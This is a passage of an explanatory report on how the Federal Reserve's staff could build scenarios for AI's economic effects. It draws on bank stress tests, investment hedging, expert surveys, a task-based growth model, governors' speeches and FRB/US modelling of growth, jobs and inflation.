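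Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would weaken the tests considerably and leave banks less resilient. A harsher critic is Christopher Appel, who was one of the Fed's staff contacts for the averaging proposal and now works at the campaign group Better Markets. Appel thinks the annual test has become too hollow to set capital requirements at all. He argues that the Fed should instead use stress tests flexibly, to find weak points and challenge the banks' own assumptions.

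A bank that knows the models in detail can move into loans whose risk they underestimate, and so lower its measured risk without lowering its actual risk. Public comment also takes time, so the October proposal moved the starting date of the test from 31 December to 30 September. If the results still come out in June, they will describe banks as they were almost nine months earlier, up from almost six. That could matter if lending to AI companies grows quickly. Averaging adds a further delay, as the Fed acknowledged in its proposal. On the other hand, outsiders can find mistakes in a published model, and a bank that has to raise billions of dollars because of a calculation can fairly ask to see it.

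### How much of an AI slump the test covers

The 2026 scenario already includes a bigger fall in share prices than the one that followed the internet boom. The Fed attributes the fall to a general loss of appetite for risk, with no special role for AI. Much of the calculation doesn't depend on the cause. For example, a model that estimates losses on a portfolio of shares uses the size of the price fall, so it gives the same result whether investors were disappointed by AI or frightened by a war.

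The cause of a recession affects who loses money. The recession in the test is especially hard on property and corporate debt, and it leads to heavy losses on credit cards. A slump that began with AI might do more harm to companies that build data centres, their suppliers and their lenders. A bank with few property loans and many loans to these businesses could do well in the test but badly in an AI slump. The test also leaves out losses to bondholders and non-bank lenders, although those losses can spread to the rest of the economy.

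Warsh's boom with job losses is further from anything in the test. Households that lost their incomes might stop paying their credit cards and mortgages, but banks' business customers could be thriving. In the Fed's scenario, every major part of the economy gets worse together, so it cannot show how far thriving businesses would offset banks' losses on household loans.

The Levy Economics Institute objects to another assumption, that interest rates fall when unemployment rises. In the 2026 scenario, the three-month Treasury rate, which stays close to the federal funds rate, drops by 3.6 points to 0.1 percent. The Fed might not cut so far if inflation were also high, for example because energy costs rose. Banks would then have more bad loans while their fixed-rate bonds and mortgages lost value, and depositors might leave for better returns elsewhere. The institute argues that the test counts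 the extra income banks earn from high rates but only part of these losses.

This is a serious gap while inflation is well above the Fed's goal. A slump in which AI profits disappoint but electricity and chips stay expensive would be quite different from the recession in the official scenario. The banks wouldn't necessarily fail in such a slump, because their combined ratio of 12.8 percent and projected low of 11.2 percent leave a good deal of room for error.

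### Bull, base and bear cases

An investor who owns shares in an AI company needs to estimate what the shares will be worth, which is a much narrower problem than the Fed's. Analysts commonly describe three cases. In the bull case most things go well, in the bear case most things go badly, and the base case is what they consider most likely. Many also give each case a probability and calculate a weighted average.

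Suppose a share costs $100 today. In the bull case it is worth $160 in a year, in the base case $105 and in the bear case $40. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the investor gives the base case a probability of 50 percent and the others 25 percent each, the weighted value is:

0.25 × 160 + 0.50 × 105 + 0.25 × 40 = $102.50

The weighted value is a little more than the price, so the share looks slightly cheap. If five percentage points of probability move from the bull case to the bear case, the weighted value drops to $96.50 and the share looks expensive. Nobody can measure these probabilities accurately enough to tell 25 percent from 30, so the method is more useful for finding out what an investor must believe than for deciding whether that belief is true.

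The Fed would also find the cases too coarse. Investors care about profits, which could be excellent in both Warsh's shared boom and his boom with job losses, so both belong in the bull case. Profits might even be higher in the boom with job losses, because companies would save on wages. But the Fed has an employment goal, so the difference between the two booms is one of the most important things for it to know. Even good Wall Street forecasts of AI profits may therefore be of limited help to the Fed's staff.

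### Limits and hedges set in advance

The weighted value of $102.50 also does not show how large the loss could be. Only the base case ends near that figure, and in the bear case the investor loses 60 percent. A fund therefore usually decides beforehand how large a loss it can tolerate.

Suppose a fund with $1 billion has a rule that no bear case may cost it more than 3 percent, or $30 million. Since the share could lose 60 percent in the bear case, the fund may own at most $50 million of it. The rule doesn't depend on how likely the bear case is, so the limit would be the same at a probability of 5 percent.

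The fund can also buy a hedge, an investment that pays off when the main one does badly. One example is a put option, the right to sell a share at a fixed price. Suppose the fund pays $12 per share for the right to sell at $80 in a year.

| Case | Probability | Share alone | Share with put option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bull | 25% | $160 | $148 |
| Base | 50% | $105 | $93 |
| Bear | 25% | $40 | $68 |
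| Weighted value | | $102.50 | $100.50 |

The hedge costs the fund $2 a share on average but saves it $28 a share in the bear case. This cuts the worst loss from $60 a share to $32, so the fund could own almost $94 million of the shares under the same $30 million limit. Someone else has to take the other side of the trade and pay the fund if the price collapses.

A cheaper precaution is an order to sell automatically if the price falls to, say, $75. With this contingency plan, the managers don't have to decide during a panic, when they may be tempted to wait for a recovery. But the price can fall from $80 to $60 overnight, with no chance to sell at $75. And if many funds have similar orders, their selling pushes the price down further.

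### The war rooms of January 2025

Large banks plan more loosely when the news is hard to follow. Pringle cites JPMorgan, which assembled a "war room" in January 2025 to evaluate the policies Donald Trump had campaigned on. Bank of America and Citigroup reportedly set up similar teams to support investors.

A war room brings together people who normally work apart so that they can quickly agree on what an announcement means and how to respond. If a president announced a tariff on Friday evening, the lawyers could establish which goods it covered, the lending staff could list the customers who import them, and someone could start calling those customers on Saturday. Knowing who has the authority to act would help as much as having studied the policy beforehand.

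The comparison with the Fed is fairly weak on this point. The banks were preparing for decisions that somebody else would make within weeks, often with advance notice. AI's effects on productivity and jobs will probably appear over years, in figures that arrive late and that statisticians later revise, so a team that can respond over a weekend has little advantage. Of Warsh's three scenarios, a war room would be most useful for the slump, because share prices could collapse in days.

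### Preparing for an attack on payments

Speed matters even more in a cyberattack on the payment system, which Warsh may have had in mind when he mentioned critical infrastructure. The Fed runs Fedwire, which banks use to send each other large sums. Suppose attackers shut it down at two in the afternoon, when one bank is waiting for $5 billion that it needs for its own payments that evening. The bank is financially sound, but without that money it can't pay its creditors, and by night the trouble has spread to banks that had nothing to do with the first payment.

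A GDP forecast under these conditions would be of little use that afternoon. The Fed would need someone with clear authority to stop the system, and engineers with a clean copy of the day's transactions. The engineers would have to check this copy before reconnecting, since false records could do more lasting damage than the shutdown. The Fed could quickly lend the waiting bank $5 billion overnight only if the bank had already pledged collateral (assets the Fed can keep if the bank doesn't repay). Staff at both institutions would need a way to reach each other if the usual networks were down. This outline is illustrative, and the Fed's actual plans may differ.

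The attacks on New York on 11 September 2001 disrupted payments and communications between banks. The Fed announced the same day that it was open and operating and that banks could borrow from it. It could offer this without having predicted the attacks because its lending facility already worked.

Probabilities still matter in this kind of planning, mainly for deciding how much to spend. A second backup centre may be worth building if a serious attack is expected once in ten years, but not if it is expected once in a thousand. AI could change that estimate by making attacks cheaper. But the preparations would be much the same whether or not the attackers had used AI. Most of them don't require a vote by the FOMC, and cutting the federal funds rate would not get payments through a broken system.

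### One interest rate for every scenario

A bank that can survive a 58 percent fall in share prices can usually survive a 30 percent fall too, so the Fed can learn much from testing banks against one severe recession. If that recession never comes, holding extra capital may have reduced the bank's lending or its shareholders' earnings, but it still protected the bank in milder downturns. The Fed can also add scenarios easily. When it tests a trading bank against two market shocks, it uses the larger loss, and it could do the same with ten.

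The FOMC can't set interest rates by preparing for a single worst case. Suppose the best federal funds rate would be 5 percent in an AI boom with rising inflation and 2 percent in a slump (again, invented numbers). If the FOMC set 2 percent to prepare for the slump and the boom arrived, it would make inflation worse. If it set 5 percent and the slump arrived, it would add to unemployment. Neither scenario is a milder version of the other, so preparing for one doesn't cover both.

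An investor in the same position could buy the shares together with a put option and do tolerably well either way, or sell and wait. The FOMC must set one rate for the whole economy, and holding it steady is also a choice, with different consequences in each scenario. The committee can get some protection by moving in small steps and reversing them later, but it can't buy insurance against choosing the wrong rate.

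The FOMC's decision also changes how likely each scenario is. If the FOMC raised the federal funds rate by a full percentage point, companies would pay more to borrow for data centres, share prices would probably fall, and the slump would become more likely. When one ordinary investor sells shares in an AI company, the company's prospects stay about the same. Large funds do move prices when they all sell together, and the Fed noted in its averaging proposal that capital requirements can affect the whole economy through bank lending, but the FOMC sets rates in order to change the economy.

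The staff cannot simply reuse the stress test's recession for interest-rate policy, mainly because the scenario assumes that short-term rates fall to 0.1 percent. For a bank supervisor, that is a reasonable guess about what the FOMC would do, but the FOMC would be assuming the very decision it was using the scenario to make.

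## Choosing the AI scenarios and their numbers

The stress test's recession isn't suitable, so the Fed's staff need scenarios made for AI. They first have to decide whether a scenario should describe the technology or the economy. A technology scenario might be that by 2030 AI can do almost any programming job that would take a person a week. Economists then work out how that affects growth and jobs. An economic scenario might combine strong growth with rising unemployment, without specifying what sort of AI caused them.

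Warsh described economic outcomes without specifying the AI behind them. His scenario of a boom with job losses could follow from highly capable AI that companies adopt slowly, or from less capable AI that they adopt immediately. He has not said whether the staff began with assumptions about the technology or just put faster productivity growth into their models.

Starting scenarios from what AI can do is practical because researchers can test whether a system can do a job long before any effect appears in GDP. But the FOMC responds to inflation and unemployment, and equally capable AI could produce very different economies.

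### What economists expect from faster AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tried to measure how different those economies might be. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Ezra Karger works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, but the paper is not a Fed publication, and Warsh has not said that the Board's staff use it.

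The survey described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and cuts years of research to months or days.

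An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Respondents had to judge AI's abilities separately from its adoption, since regulation or habit might delay the use of even excellent AI. They gave each scenario a probability and then forecast the economy under it. The table shows average probabilities and the medians of all other figures.

| Economists' answers for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
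|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Workers' share of income | 55% | 54% | 52% |

Without assuming a particular scenario, the economists gave a median forecast of 2.5 percent annual growth, barely above the 2.4 percent of 2021 to 2025. This seems low given the 61 percent chance they assigned to moderate or rapid AI progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter article by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, summarises the economists' written reasons. They wrote that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that trade wars and an ageing population may offset some of the gains.

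People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so Warsh's boom with job losses could happen even though the unemployment row seems to leave little room for it. The economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to be 2.2 percentage points lower in 2030 with rapid progress than with slow progress, which is about six million people at today's population (illustrative arithmetic). A Fed scenario that reported only the unemployment rate could miss most of the job losses.

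The sample is small and not very American. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and fewer than 150 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only 35 percent of the economists were from North America. They gave more weight to under-represented kinds of economists, but this changed the results little.

### Where the disagreement lies

Karger and colleagues found that economists who disagree about growth do not disagree mainly about how good AI will get. They combined the economists' ranges for growth up to 2030 into one distribution and split its variance, a measure of spread, by cause.

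| Why forecasts of growth to 2030 vary | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, for a given level of AI | 79% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, for a given level of AI | 16% |
| Uncertainty and disagreement about the level of AI | 5% |

Two published summaries of this result are consistent, though they give very different impressions. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the researchers as attributing only 5.2 percent of the variance to differences between scenarios. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, an August 2026 commentary on what the Fed's task force should do, reports that disagreement about economic effects matters about 50 times as much as disagreement about capabilities. Most of the 5.2 percent comes from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario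 will occur, and only about 0.3 percent comes from disagreement among economists about the scenarios' odds.

The largest share, 79 percent, deserves more attention than it gets. Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist's range for annual growth ran from 1.2 to 5.5 percent, with a one-in-ten chance of growth below that range and a one-in-ten chance of growth above it. The bottom of that range is lower than the median growth forecast for slow progress.

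There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact shares. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of those two will happen counts as disagreement about economics. The shares also depend on what these economists believe. In an invented example in the paper's appendix, two forecasters expect growth of 6 or 8 percent with rapid AI and about 2 percent otherwise, and 89 percent of the variance lies between the scenarios.

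If the Fed's staff specified only how capable AI becomes, most of the uncertainty about growth would remain. They could learn more by holding AI's capabilities fixed and varying how quickly companies adopt the technology and what happens to the workers it replaces.

### The odds of rapid progress have probably changed

AI advanced quickly after the survey closed, so the 14 percent figure is already old. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same three scenarios slightly later, between 9 February and 2 March 2026, in another of its surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It has run LEAP monthly since mid-2025.

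| Median answers | Main survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress: economists | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of rapid progress: AI experts | 15% | 23% |
| Chance of rapid progress: superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| Growth with rapid progress: economists | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Growth with rapid progress: AI experts | 3.7% | 4.0% |

The economists in the main survey gave rapid AI progress a median probability of 10 percent. The average was higher, at 14 percent, because a few of them gave much higher odds. The LEAP economists gave rapid progress twice the probability but expected about the same growth from it. Karger and colleagues caution that this gap doesn't prove opinions changed, because the two surveys reached different people at different times.

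In August, Money and Banking reported the panel's answers to a broader question about how important AI will eventually be. Members most often ranked AI with electricity and the car, and they gave it roughly a one-in-three chance of matching the printing press. (A member of the panel co-wrote the commentary.) LEAP has private funding and is due to end in 2028, so the Fed could not count on it for scenarios that run to 2030.

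### A model built from tasks

A survey shows what people believe about the effects of AI, but not how those effects come about. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how they come about, starting from the work itself. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. Chad Jones, one of its authors, also helps lead the Fed's task force, but there is no evidence that the Fed's staff use the model.

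The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. AI affects only the tasks of "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62 percent of American workers. Whoever builds a scenario chooses how many of the economy's tasks AI can affect, how often companies use it for them, and how much it improves productivity each time. In the middle scenario these inputs are 30 percent, 40 percent and 0.45, a logarithmic measure of a gain of about 57 percent. Labour earns 60 percent of income, so the gain in total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) is roughly:

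0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent

GDP rises by more than this because companies install machines to replace some workers. By 2030, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger and GDP is 8.3 percent larger than they would have been without AI.

The next inputs determine how AI affects workers. AI can help a person do a task or take it over, and new tasks for people may replace some of those lost. When AI takes over many tasks, companies need fewer cognitive workers. Wages in those jobs fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, so companies lay people off. The unemployed have to look for other kinds of work, and switching takes time, as when a software engineer retrains as an electrician.

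| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often companies use it for them | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | – | 35% | 57% | over 100% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | | |
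| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The results differ so much because the inputs are multiplied together. From the modest to the extreme scenario, each of the first three inputs rises by a factor of 2.5 to 3, so their product rises by a factor of 20. Korinek and colleagues chose values that span the published predictions, from sceptical academic estimates to accounts of explosive growth.

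These results are hard to reconcile with the economists' forecasts. Growth from 2025 to 2029 averages about 2.3 percent a year in the modest scenario, 3.6 percent in the substantial one and 7.9 percent in the extreme one. These averages are illustrative and add the model's gains from AI to its 2 percent growth without AI. The median economist expected growth of only 3.3 percent if AI surpasses people at most tasks. A Fed economist choosing a growth rate for "rapid AI" could find respectable support for either 3.3 or 7.9 percent.

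The public's answers show a similar gap. In August 2026 the researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. They ran each person's answers through the model instead of asking for a growth forecast. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI, or growth of about 3.7 percent a year over the same five years. When Karger's team asked members of the public for a growth forecast directly, the median was 2.4 percent. The surveys were months apart and reached different people, but the difference in questions probably explains part of the gap. People may not work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or they may rightly expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

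The omissions are serious for a central bank. The model has no business cycle, financial crises or "sticky" prices (prices that companies are slow to change), so it can't produce Warsh's slump or an inflation path. It also doesn't account for the further job losses that follow when people who lose their jobs spend less, so its unemployment figures may be too low.

Those figures also depend heavily on how fast wages adjust, and economists have no agreed estimate of that speed. In the extreme scenario, overall unemployment is 3.1 percent if wages adjust at once and 15.2 percent if they adjust very slowly. With instant adjustment, cognitive workers keep their jobs but earn 42 percent less than they would without AI.

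The model gives little support, at least before 2030, to Warsh's hope that AI will keep growth high by speeding up the search for ideas. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been. The researchers think this figure is probably too low, because in their model better research doesn't lead to better AI.

They attach no probabilities to the three scenarios, which they offer as a way to compare the consequences of different assumptions.

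### Barr's scenarios

Fed governor Michael Barr described AI scenarios well before Warsh did. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Barr, 2025) sets out two. In one, AI spreads briskly, or advances quickly and then levels off, and jobs remain plentiful. In the other, AI transforms the economy and takes over a broad range of existing jobs.

Nine months later, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) set out three scenarios. In the first, AI is adopted gradually, productivity grows at least as strongly as in the late 1990s, and most displaced workers find new jobs. In the second, a "jobless boom", layoffs soar and many people eventually leave the workforce for good. In the third, AI stalls for lack of data, electricity or money, or a bust abruptly ends the investment, and the main danger is to the financial system rather than to jobs.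 Barr compared this to the overbuilding of American railways in the late nineteenth century and of fibre-optic networks around 2000.

Barr thought the evidence in February 2026 best fitted gradual adoption, but he didn't rule out the other two scenarios. He was giving his own views, not the Board's. His three scenarios are close to the three that Warsh presented in November, but no public source shows whether the staff started from Barr's.

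| | Little change | Shared boom | Boom with job losses | Slump led by share prices | Numbers | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsh | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Barr (February 2026) | AI stalls | Gradual adoption | "Jobless boom" | AI bust | None | None |
| Karger and colleagues | Slow, moderate | Rapid, in part | Rapid, in part | None | Yes | Yes |
| Korinek and colleagues | Modest | Substantial, in part | Extreme | None | Yes | None |

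The last two rows match only loosely, because neither study was designed to describe Warsh's cases. Warsh distinguished his two booms by whether AI mostly helps workers or replaces them. Korinek's team raise AI's power and its tendency to replace workers together, so they have no scenario in which very powerful AI mostly helps people do their jobs. Their model could produce one, and they have put a version online in which anyone can change the inputs.

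Warsh's set lacks a scenario in which little happens. Barr's third scenario is one: AI ends up like email, which everyone uses but which didn't transform the economy. Andreessen's prediction of stagnation would fit this scenario too.

### Strong AI with a market crash

None of the four sets includes a stock market crash in which AI still raises productivity. Warsh's slump comes without productivity gains, and in Barr's stall or bust the gains are modest and fade. Yet something close to the missing scenario happened after 2000, when share prices collapsed while productivity held up.

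AI could repeat the pattern if competition passes most of the gains to customers. In an invented example, a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre and expects to earn $2 billion a year from it. Rivals build their own, and the price of computing falls by half. The data centre is as busy as planned, but the company earns only $1 billion a year and can't repay its lenders. If many companies made the same mistake, share prices and investment would fall while the rest of the economy was becoming more productive. The FOMC would then face weak spending while capacity was growing, whereas in Warsh's slump the economy doesn't gain that capacity.

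The sets also treat some scenarios as alternatives when they could happen one after another. Barr expects AI to disrupt jobs painfully for a fairly short time, after which the labour market will adjust and real wages will rise. That is Warsh's boom with job losses followed by his shared boom. A crash could come first, as it did with the railways. The staff could describe each scenario as a path with dates, so the committee could see which ones might follow others.

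### How many scenarios, and how extreme

One way to count the possible scenarios is to ask three yes-or-no questions. Does AI raise productivity a lot? Does it displace workers faster than they find new jobs? Do share prices collapse? The answers can combine in eight ways, and Warsh's scenarios cover three of them.

Few policymakers could keep eight detailed AI scenarios in mind while setting interest rates. The staff's briefing book often had six or seven scenarios, but those were mostly quick variations on a single model. It makes sense to add a scenario only if it would call for a different interest rate from the ones already on the list, or the same rate at a different time. By that test, the best additions to Warsh's three are probably the case of little change and the crash with strong AI.

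The next choice is how far apart to set the scenarios' numbers. Using the economists' medians would produce cautious scenarios. Even the highest growth rate, 3.3 percent, would be below the 4.7 percent growth of 1999, on the revised figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. Money and Banking points out that the median for rapid progress comes from the widest range of answers in the survey, with some respondents expecting growth above 10 percent by 2050.

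The Fed's past scenarios often understated the size of a change, which is a reason to choose more extreme ones for AI. The staff could set the boom's growth rate at 5.5 percent, near the top of the economists' range for rapid progress, instead of using the middle of the range. The 15.4 percent growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is useful for finding where a model breaks down, but less useful for an ordinary policy meeting because it would make all the other scenarios look alike.

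The scenarios also have to run long enough to diverge. In the Korinek model, almost all the divergence comes after 2027, so a table that ended that year would show three nearly identical rows.

### Whether to attach probabilities

Warsh's scenarios as they stand couldn't have meaningful probabilities, because no exact path for the economy has any real chance of coming true. A probability has to apply to a group of similar outcomes. Karger's team asked which of its three scenarios would best match AI in 2030, so every outcome belonged to one of them and the probabilities added up to 100 percent. The Fed's staff would need either broader scenarios or a category for everything else, which by Warsh's own account would be the largest.

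If the Fed gives three scenarios without probabilities, however, readers may well treat them as equally likely. That would give rapid AI progress a one-in-three chance, more than double the economists' 14 percent.

Some arithmetic shows how much the odds matter for growth. Weighting the economists' three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent

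Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress raises the result by only about 0.1 points. Keeping the original probabilities but using the average growth rates from the Korinek model (2.3, 3.6 and 7.9 percent) gives 3.7 percent. This pairing is only illustrative, because the two sets of scenarios don't describe the same things. But it suggests that the staff should spend more time working out what rapid AI would do than debating whether its probability is 14 or 24 percent.

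Rough odds would still help the FOMC, particularly if the staff asked for them in the same way every few months, because a large change would be worth discussing even if nobody trusted the exact figure. A range would be more accurate than a single figure, because the middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7 and 20 percent, or about one in fifteen to one in five.

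### The middle case and the baseline

When three scenarios are presented in order of size, many people will take the middle one as the forecast. The names "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" make this more likely, as does the finding by Korinek and colleagues that the median American's answers lead to almost the same result as their substantial scenario. A newspaper could easily report that experts expect AI to add 8 percent to GDP by 2030, although the researchers do not make that prediction.

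Warsh's scenarios have less of this problem because they differ in kind. A boom with job losses, for example, is not the midpoint between a shared boom and a slump. If the staff add numbers, they could keep the descriptive names and avoid listing the scenarios in order of growth rate. An even number of scenarios also helps because no row is in the middle. If a middle case is the forecast, as at the Bank of England in November 2024, the central bank can say so.

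The Fed's best protection is to give its existing baseline forecast its own row in the table, so that no scenario has to serve as the baseline. But the baseline must assume something about AI, and the Fed hasn't disclosed what its staff assume. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that they already expect AI to make GDP 3 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. A scenario in which AI makes GDP 8.3 percent larger is then only about 5 percent above the baseline. If the staff added the full 8.3 percent to the baseline, they would count the 3 percent twice.

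## Modelling growth, jobs, inflation and share prices

FOMC members cannot do much with a scenario until it includes quarterly figures for GDP growth, unemployment and inflation. Economists get these figures by running the scenario's assumptions through a model.

The Fed has not disclosed which models its staff use for the AI scenarios. The obvious candidate is FRB/US, the Board's large model of the American economy, which the staff have used for most of their past scenarios. But Warsh called the frameworks "stylized", which better fits a much smaller model. The staff may also be using several models.

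### How FRB/US works

The Board's staff have used FRB/US since 1996, and anyone can download its equations and data from the Fed's website. Many of the equations are definitions, such as the one that sets GDP equal to the sum of its parts. The rest describe how households, companies and investors behave, and the staff estimated them from decades of American data.

The user starts from a baseline forecast. They can then change an input that comes from outside the model, such as the trend in productivity, or override an equation, for example by making share prices 30 percent lower than the equation would give. The computer then solves all the equations together, quarter by quarter, to produce a new path to compare with the baseline.

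If share prices are lower, households are poorer and gradually spend less. Companies sell less, so they order fewer machines and employ fewer people. Unemployment rises, and wages and prices grow more slowly. The federal funds rate then falls, which lowers mortgage rates and supports share prices, so some of the lost spending returns. Most of this takes several quarters, because the equations allow for the cost of changing plans.

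The user also has to choose how people in the model form expectations. In one version of FRB/US they forecast from past patterns, and in another they know what the model will produce and act on it immediately. Suppose AI will make the country 5 percent richer in five years. In the first version households wait until growth picks up before spending more, while in the second they start spending some of that money now, before the economy can produce the extra goods. The same assumption about AI can therefore produce more inflation in the early years in the second version.

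Finally, the user has to assume how the FOMC will set interest rates, either by applying a policy rule or by fixing the rate in advance, as the European Central Bank's staff do in their scenarios. A recession in the results may be mild only because the assumed rate cuts were large.

### A small example

Three equations are enough to show how a scenario becomes a path. Their coefficients are invented, though of an ordinary size:

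output gap = extra demand − extra capacity

change in unemployment = −0.5 × output gap

inflation = expected inflation + 0.25 × output gap

Suppose companies building data centres add 0.25 percent to total spending every quarter for two years, then keep spending at the new level. The data centres add nothing to the economy's capacity in the first year, because they take time to build and customers take time to learn how to use them. After that, they add 0.2 percent to capacity each quarter.

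The table shows every fourth quarter. In the last three rows, the FOMC keeps the federal funds rate one percentage point above the baseline for the first two years, which lowers spending by 0.8 percent a year later.

| Difference from baseline | Quarter 4 | Quarter 8 | Quarter 12 | Quarter 16 | Quarter 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, % | +1.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Capacity, % | 0 | +0.8 | +1.6 | +2.4 | +3.2 |
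| Output gap, points | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Unemployment, points | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Inflation, points | +0.25 | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| **With a higher interest rate** | | | | | |
| Output gap, points | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Unemployment, points | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Inflation, points | +0.25 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

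AI raises inflation for about three years and then lowers it, because demand rises before capacity does. The higher interest rate removes most of the extra inflation in the second year, but it still holds back spending in the third, when the new capacity would have offset much of that inflation anyway. Unemployment is then above the baseline instead of below it.

The rows for quarter 20 also reflect an unrealistic policy assumption. With unemployment 0.6 points higher and inflation lower, a real committee would probably have cut rates by then.

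If people come to expect inflation of 3 percent instead of 2, every figure in both inflation rows of the table rises by a full percentage point, over three times the largest effect of AI. Fed governor Christopher Waller has a similar worry. He said in November that businesses increasingly believe their customers can handle price increases of about 3 percent (Rugaber 2026, *Fed minutes*).

### Demand before supply in 2026

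The American economy in 2026 looked much like the first two columns of the table. Warsh said in October that capital spending was historically high as a share of GDP. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment accounted for roughly 65 percent of growth over three quarters (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*).

That share of the 2.4 percent growth in the first half of the year would be about 1.6 percentage points. Slok thinks the true figure is somewhat smaller because companies buy many of the chips and much of the equipment abroad, which adds to other countries' output. If, for illustration, a third of the spending went on imports, the contribution would be about one percentage point.

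Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reported in June that some Fed officials saw clearer evidence of AI investment raising demand for labour and equipment than of widespread productivity gains. Wolf Street's *AI Investment Mania Has Begun to Percolate through the Economy* (2026) quotes the minutes of that month's FOMC meeting, where some participants expected the productivity gains to lag behind the boost to demand.

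The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026) record large price increases for data-centre materials such as chips and steel, and pressure on the prices of smartphones, computers, software and electricity. Several participants thought the effect of AI investment on consumers was limited to a few such categories. Several others thought the investment was already pushing up prices more broadly, or soon would, by raising total spending. A few said it was too early to tell.

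This disagreement matters for modelling. Suppose technology goods make up 3 percent of what households buy and their prices rise by 10 percent (invented figures). That adds 0.3 percentage points to inflation for one year, and the effect ends once prices stop rising. A staff economist could add it to the forecast by hand. If AI has instead pushed total spending above the economy's capacity, the upward pressure on inflation will last until capacity catches up or spending falls.

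By autumn, more of the evidence favoured the broader explanation. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026) still mention only technology-related goods among AI's effects on consumer prices. In October, according to the minutes quoted by Lichtenberg, many participants said that demand from the AI buildout was straining supply and raising the prices of such goods. Several now saw price pressure spreading "beyond industries directly affected by data center construction". The Chinese financial site 中财网 reports in *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026) that some also said the investment surge could push demand further ahead of supply if capacity grew more slowly than expected.

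The inflation figures had barely changed. Bureaucracy Times' *The AI Inflation Paradox* (2026) gives the staff's October estimates for the year to September as 3.6 percent for total inflation and about 3.1 percent for core inflation, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 percent a month earlier using the same method. But Waller pointed out that core inflation had run at an annual rate of about 3.5 percent over the latest three months.

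It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI, because tariffs and energy costs were raising prices at the same time and the staff did not publish a figure for each cause. Most participants in October expected inflation to fall as all three pressures faded, but according to the minutes, a "vast majority" worried that it could persist even then.

AI borrowing may also be raising interest rates for other borrowers. According to the September minutes, some market commentators thought companies borrowing heavily to build AI infrastructure were competing with the government for investors' money, which was helping to push up government bond yields. Mortgage rates usually follow those yields. Rugaber reported that mortgage rates had topped 7 percent in recent months and home sales had slumped. A model that counts data-centre construction but not its effect on house-building would overstate how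 much AI adds to total demand.

### The three scenarios

Warsh described growth and employment in all three of his scenarios, but share prices only in the slump. The other entries in this table are inferences about what an ordinary model would probably produce, and the timing is approximate.

| | Shared boom | Boom with job losses | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Rises at once | Rises at first, then weakens as people lose jobs | Falls within a few quarters |
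| Capacity | Rises after a year or more | Rises after a year or more, with fewer workers | Grows more slowly for years |
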